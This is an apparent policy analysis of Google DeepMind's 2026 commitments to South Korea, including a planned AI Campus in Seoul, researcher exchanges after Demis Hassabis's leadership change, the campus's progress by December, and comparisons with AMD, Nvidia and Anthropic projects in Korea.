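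A Google spokesperson disputed this and told Nolan that the laboratory would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and many other leaders would stay in London. But Reuters reported that staff learned at a meeting on 6 August that some teams were moving out of Google DeepMind and into the parent company. Google declined to answer Reuters's questions about the move. The Korean site WikiTree, in its account of the Reuters story, said the teams were non-technical. They could include the people who manage government partnerships, but neither outlet said so.

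Others thought less had changed. Albergotti's sources said Hassabis had been gradually withdrawing from daily management for at least a year and that nobody had pushed him out. In *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers argued that the news "doesn't mean much" because Kavukcuoglu already ran the laboratory day to day.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Hassabis could have been glad to step aside, and Google could still have used the change to tie the laboratory more closely to its products. Cai's source said that senior leaders in Google's cloud business, its main source of AI revenue, welcomed Kavukcuoglu and expected him to make Gemini more product-oriented. A campus for Korean scientists is at best a small part of delivering the Gemini roadmap, which Kavukcuoglu described as his "primary focus", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping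 aside*.

If Albergotti is right about the timing, Hassabis was already handing over some of his duties when Lee asked him for researchers in April. Those duties were mainly Gemini and Google's consumer AI, so he may still have been firmly in charge of the scientific work. In any case, as chief executive he could have agreed to send people.

### Who now answers for the Korean promises

Google does not appear to have said publicly since August who is responsible for its Korean commitments, and the two memos do not mention Korea, so the last column of this table is inferred from the new reporting lines.

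| Promise | Who made it in April | Who would probably have to act now |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Campus | Google DeepMind, in writing, on Google's behalf | Google, under Pichai |
| Scientific models and joint research | Google DeepMind, in writing | Kavukcuoglu, probably through Kohli's team |
| Internships | Google DeepMind in writing ("exploring"), and Hassabis in person | Kavukcuoglu |
| Safety research with the Korean AISI | Google DeepMind, in writing | Kavukcuoglu |
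| At least ten researchers | Hassabis in conversation, according to Kim Yong-beom | Kavukcuoglu for Google DeepMind's staff, Pichai for the rest of Google |

The written promises are the company's commitments, so they should survive a change of manager. The campus is the safest of them, because Google DeepMind promised it on Google's behalf, and Hassabis did not run Google's Seoul offices even as chief executive. The greater independence that some engineers feared losing would not have helped much with a building that is part of the parent company's operations.

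The scientific work also has some continuity, since Kohli still led the AI for Science team when the Financial Times interviewed him for its July report. He also co-wrote the February announcement of the National Partnerships for AI and the offer to American laboratories. He is probably better placed than Hassabis to tell Korean officials which scientists could come to Seoul.

The promise of ten researchers is the one most vulnerable to the change of leadership, because it was made in a conversation. Hassabis can no longer assign staff himself, and Kavukcuoglu never agreed to the promise. Kim Yong-beom, who told the public about it, left his own post within four weeks of the change at Google DeepMind.

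Google could still ask the two executives who went to the meeting with Hassabis what he said, and Lee, who wanted the researchers, was still president. The Korean government could ask Kavukcuoglu or Pichai to confirm in writing how many researchers would come, when they would start and how long they would stay. Even a refusal would be more useful to the ministry than planning around an oral answer from April.

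### Whether Google can spare the people

Google DeepMind was still growing in the summer, though much more slowly than before. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks AI talent, showing that the laboratory was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to one. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Google DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

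Ten people would be a small loss to a laboratory of this size, so these figures do not make the Korean request unrealistic, but the choice of people matters more. Google was trying to catch up in AI coding, and one engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for "quite a long time", so Kavukcuoglu would probably be reluctant to send experienced Gemini engineers to Seoul. Scientists working on genomics or weather might be easier to release, and they would suit the campus better.

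He would also have to find people who want to go. Nolan's sources described large bonuses to keep some Google staff, and engineers leaving for rivals before those companies went public. A few years in Gangnam might appeal to a Korean researcher who wants to return home, but it would be hard to persuade someone worried about missing the most important work in California.

Zeki's researchers also noted that the fall in the laboratory's hiring ratio coincided with tighter rules on what its scientists could publish, and thought the rules might have made the laboratory less attractive to research-minded staff. The same rules could put off partners at Seoul National University and KAIST, whose careers depend on publishing. They would be sensible to settle publication rights before starting a joint project, particularly now that the laboratory's head has made Gemini the priority.

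### Whether Hassabis's new role could help

Hassabis's new role gives him little direct power over scientists, though the title sounds promising for a scientific campus. An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai that Hassabis would have few direct reports and would explore research and strategy on how AGI affects society. Pichai wrote in his memo that Hassabis would advise on Google DeepMind's models and research.

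He could still be a valuable advocate. He works closely with Pichai, he has a personal connection with Korea through AlphaGo, and Albergotti described scientific puzzles such as curing diseases as his real passion. If he told Pichai that the request for ten researchers mattered to him, Pichai would probably take it seriously. He might also have more time to visit Seoul and persuade individual scientists to go.

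Hassabis's plans for Isomorphic Labs are less clearly a benefit. He wrote that he would be "leaning into" his role there, and the company works on the same problem as K-Moonshot's drug mission. But it is a separate business and was not a party to the April agreement. It could become a useful partner for Korean drug companies, or it could take up time Hassabis might otherwise have given to the campus.

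Hassabis's new job fits best with the part of his conversation with Lee about international rules. He now has more freedom to work on AI standards, and Korea wants a say in them. So the Korean government may find him more useful as a contact on AI governance than for sending it researchers.

### Reactions in Korea and Google's silence on the campus

Korean newspapers covered the reshuffle mainly as a story about Google losing talent. iNews24 illustrated its report with a photograph of Hassabis speaking at the April signing in Seoul but did not discuss the agreement he signed there. Kim Mi-jung did not mention the campus in her article on the reorganisation or in her June report on Jumper's departure.

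No one has publicly attributed a delay, a cancelled project or a withdrawn offer in the Korean plan to the changes at Google DeepMind. This is fairly weak evidence that the plan is unaffected, because the two sides could be renegotiating in private. Their working group was supposed to meet by video every quarter, so it should have met at least once between August and December, and Korean officials could have asked then who was now in charge.

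Google and Kavukcuoglu have made no known public statement about the campus after August. *구글 딥마인드 수장 "AI 선두권 복귀"…AGI 개발 속도* (Lee Seung-gu, 2026) summarises an interview that Kavukcuoglu gave the Financial Times on 29 November. He said that Google was back among the leaders in frontier AI, rejected the view that it had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and said he wanted to speed up the development of AGI. These remarks match the priorities he set out in August and do not indicate whether he intends to send anyone to Seoul.

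## Progress towards opening by December 2026, compared with other companies' centres in Korea

By 6 December 2026, neither Google nor the Korean government appears to have announced the opening of the AI Campus. Yi reported that Kim Yong-beom had said in April that it would open within the year, so 25 days remained. There are also no known public reports of building work, an opening date, a director, a first joint project or Google researchers arriving to work there.

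### Whether the campus can still open on time

The deadline was achievable when Kim announced it. Google for Startups stopped using the Gangnam premises on 13 March, which left Google more than nine months to refit them, and refitting an office of that size usually takes less. But the March notice did not mention building work, and it is unclear whether or when it began.

The lack of an opening date or a director is only weak evidence of a delay. Google published its notice about a similar centre in Berlin on the day it opened, and Anthropic's representative in Korea joined the company only two weeks before its Seoul office opened in June. The lack of news about researchers is stronger evidence. People who move to Seoul from London or California need visas, homes and something to work on, which take months to arrange. The Korean government had publicised its request for at least ten researchers,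 so it would probably have announced that they were coming.

Google could still hold a ceremony in December and start the research later, which would meet the deadline as Kim stated it. A delay of a few weeks into 2027 would also do little harm. The campus now looks unlikely to have resident researchers and projects under way by 31 December.

The Berlin centre gives a better idea of what a substantial opening would involve. *We're opening the Google AI Center Berlin* (Matias, 2026) describes it as a hub where researchers and developers from Google DeepMind, Google Research and Google Cloud can meet people from science, business and politics. At the opening on 5 March, Google also announced a long-term research partnership with the Technical University of Munich and the research centre Helmholtz Munich. To do the equivalent in Seoul, Google would need to name the teams that will use the campus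 and turn at least one of the collaborations that Google DeepMind was "exploring" into an agreed project.

Both German partners are based around Munich, some 500 kilometres from the Berlin centre, so Google evidently doesn't need to share a building with its research partners. Seoul National University and KAIST could likewise start work with Google DeepMind before the campus is ready, so unfinished building work would not explain why they have yet to announce a project with it.

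The Berlin centre also weakens Kim's claim that the Seoul campus would be the first of its kind in the world. It is fairly similar, and Google had opened it under a different name seven weeks before he made the claim. The Seoul campus may involve more joint research and fewer events than the Berlin centre, but Google would have to show this.

### The national science centre

The government's National AI for Science Center (NAIS) may matter more to the April agreement than the campus does, because joint projects and researcher exchanges are to focus on it. Google DeepMind wrote in April that NAIS was "due to open in May", and science minister Bae Kyung-hoon also said it would begin operating in May, according to The Asia Business Daily. Neither gave a budget.

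It is unclear whether NAIS opened on schedule. By April it had a director, who took part in the roundtable after the signing. But at a seminar on K-Moonshot in Seoul on 10 November, the ministry was still promising some of the resources planned for NAIS. It said it would standardise research data, open them up to researchers and build computing infrastructure (Song, 2026, *과기정통부, 'K문샷 정책 세미나' 개최*).

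This suggests that part of the work planned for NAIS was unfinished six months after the planned opening. The centre may have opened by then, because a government can open an institute long before its data are ready. A lack of usable data could hold up joint research even if the centre was open and Google kept all of its promises.

K-Moonshot as a whole is better established than it was in April. Its twelve missions have had directors since May, and in September the ministers responsible for science approved a strategic roadmap, which the November seminar was meant to help carry out. Song reported that the government now wants the programme to produce industrial and economic results as well as scientific ones. That could favour projects whose results a company is ready to use, such as drug development, over open-ended work in basic biology.

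With directors and a roadmap in place, Google DeepMind should find it easier to choose projects. The lack of directors and a roadmap was a reasonable excuse for slow progress in the spring, but a much weaker one by December.

### The AI Scientist Project and the talks on Google's tools

Google DeepMind had offered to advise the ministry's AI Scientist Project on using the AI co-scientist system. On 20 May, just over three weeks after the signing, ZDNet Korea reported talks about adopting it and AlphaEvolve.

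Adopting existing software is one of the quickest ways to benefit from the agreement because it doesn't require a building or resident staff. But a Korean laboratory could already use AlphaEvolve as an ordinary cloud customer, so the talks would add little unless they led to better terms or help from Google's engineers.

It is also unclear how far the AI Scientist Project has got, though the ministry has been paying for related work. On 4 June it launched a research programme that uses AI to reduce science's reliance on intuition and repeated trial and error, according to iNews24. On 24 August it started a second programme, on the underlying technology, with two teams at KAIST and one each at Seoul National University and DGIST, a science and technology institute in Daegu. Park (2026) reported that the funding would run for five years, in *KAIST·DGIST·서울대, AI로 과학 난제 해결 나선다*.

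Neither programme is clearly part of the AI Scientist Project, so their launch should not count as progress on it or as a result of the agreement with Google. The programmes could still help the partnership. Three of the four teams chosen in August are at the two universities that Google DeepMind named as early partners. These teams have funding, a common purpose and several years to work, so they are obvious candidates for a first joint project. They could also compare Google's systems with their own to help the ministry decide which parts of an AI scientist Korea needs to build itself.

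### Projects by AMD, Nvidia and Anthropic

Three other American companies announced or opened projects in Korea in 2026. The projects are very different in kind, so the table is only a rough guide to which is largest or most definite.

| Project | Main purpose | Staff | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Campus | Joint scientific research | At least 10 researchers requested | End of 2026 | No known opening by 6 December |
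| AMD's AI research centre | Joint work on AI chips and software | Hundreds of researchers to be hired | End of 2026 | Planned, as of October |
| Nvidia and SK Telecom's AI cloud | Computing power | Unclear | Unclear | Planned, as of June |
| Anthropic's Seoul office | Business, with some research ties | No number announced | None, already open | Opened on 17 June |

Google, AMD and Anthropic do not appear to have announced how much they will spend on their projects, so the projects cannot be compared by cost.

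The closest comparison is with AMD, which designs processors. On 23 July its chief executive, Lisa Su, signed an MOU with Bae in San Francisco. Under it, AMD would "begin preparations" for an AI Center of Excellence where Korean companies, universities and research institutes could test computing technology, develop software and do joint research (Nam, 2026, *AMD, science ministry team up to set up AI R&D center*). The plan is much like the one for Google's campus, which also came from an MOU with the same ministry, but it focuses on chips instead of biology and weather.

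The two sides also want to combine AMD's processors with Korean neural processing units (NPUs), chips designed specifically for AI. Different chips suit different parts of a job, so a mixture can be cheaper than one type alone. AMD would get more developers using its technology, and Korean chipmakers would get help reaching customers abroad. Both sides therefore have a commercial reason to continue the project, whereas Google's return from helping Korean scientists is less direct.

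AMD's plan became firmer within eleven weeks. On 7 October Su met the ministry's second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, in Seoul for an interim review of the July agreement (Hyun, 2026, *AMD to establish AI research center in Korea this year, hire hundreds*). AMD now said it would set up the centre by the end of the year and hire hundreds of researchers. Su also discussed possible projects with 13 Korean companies, including the AI chipmakers FuriosaAI and DEEPX. The ministry said it would turn their proposals into concrete joint projects.

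By contrast, Google's plan specified a deadline and a number of researchers from the first day, but neither Google nor the ministry appears to have added much publicly since. Their working group may have met in private, but the ministry could still report on Google's progress before the project is complete, as it did in the AMD review.

AMD had not opened its centre by October either. Recruiting hundreds of researchers in the 12 weeks left in the year would be very hard, so AMD probably meant to open the centre first and fill it later. Its hiring figure is not directly comparable with Google's ten, because many of the people AMD hires would presumably be in Korea already, and it could take them from Korean universities and companies. Korea asked Google to send researchers it already employs, who would add to the expertise in the country. Ten experienced scientists could be worth a lot to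 Korean laboratories, though they would create far fewer jobs than AMD's plan.

Nvidia and the Korean operator SK Telecom plan to build a "gigawatt-scale" AI cloud in Korea, according to AFP's *Nvidia unveils AI infrastructure deals in South Korea* (2026). A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It would power around 500,000 processors if each needed two kilowatts, including cooling, whereas the ministry planned to pool about 8,000 through NAIS. A project of this size needs land, a power supply and a great deal of money, so it is much harder to complete than an office in Gangnam. It also wouldn't replace the campus, because it would provide physical infrastructure and the campus is meant to offer expert help.

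Of the three companies, only Anthropic is known to have opened its site, an office mainly for business. Nam (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem* that, at the opening, the company pointed to customers such as Naver, which had introduced Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code across its whole engineering unit. A sales office can start with a few staff and existing customers, so it is easier to open than a research campus and is not a fair standard for judging whether Google has been slow.

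Choi Ki-young, who heads Anthropic Korea, said it would cooperate with the National AI Research Lab, a consortium that includes KAIST, Korea University and Yonsei University. This is probably the same consortium that Kim Kee-eung directs under the name National AI Research Hub. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind announced a specific project with KAIST, but the university now has more than one American AI company to work with, which should improve its position if it has to negotiate with Google over publication rights or data.

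Anthropic's experience also shows that a local office does not guarantee access to a company's best models. When reporters at the opening asked about American export controls on two of its advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the resulting ban on access by Korean institutions, company officials refused to comment. According to Nam, The Washington Post later linked the restrictions to concerns about a Korean telecom operator's alleged ties to China. The Korea Times argued in the headline of another article that the ban "highlights need for AI sovereignty".

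The same thing could happen to the Seoul campus, since one of Google DeepMind's main promises is access to its most advanced scientific models. The controls on Anthropic applied to models with strong hacking abilities, so the American government would have less reason to restrict a system that only predicts protein structures or the weather. AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve are at greater risk because they run on Gemini, a general-purpose model. If the government restricted a future version of Gemini, Korean researchers could lose access to both systems or have to use an older version, even if Google had opened the campus and sent all ten researchers.
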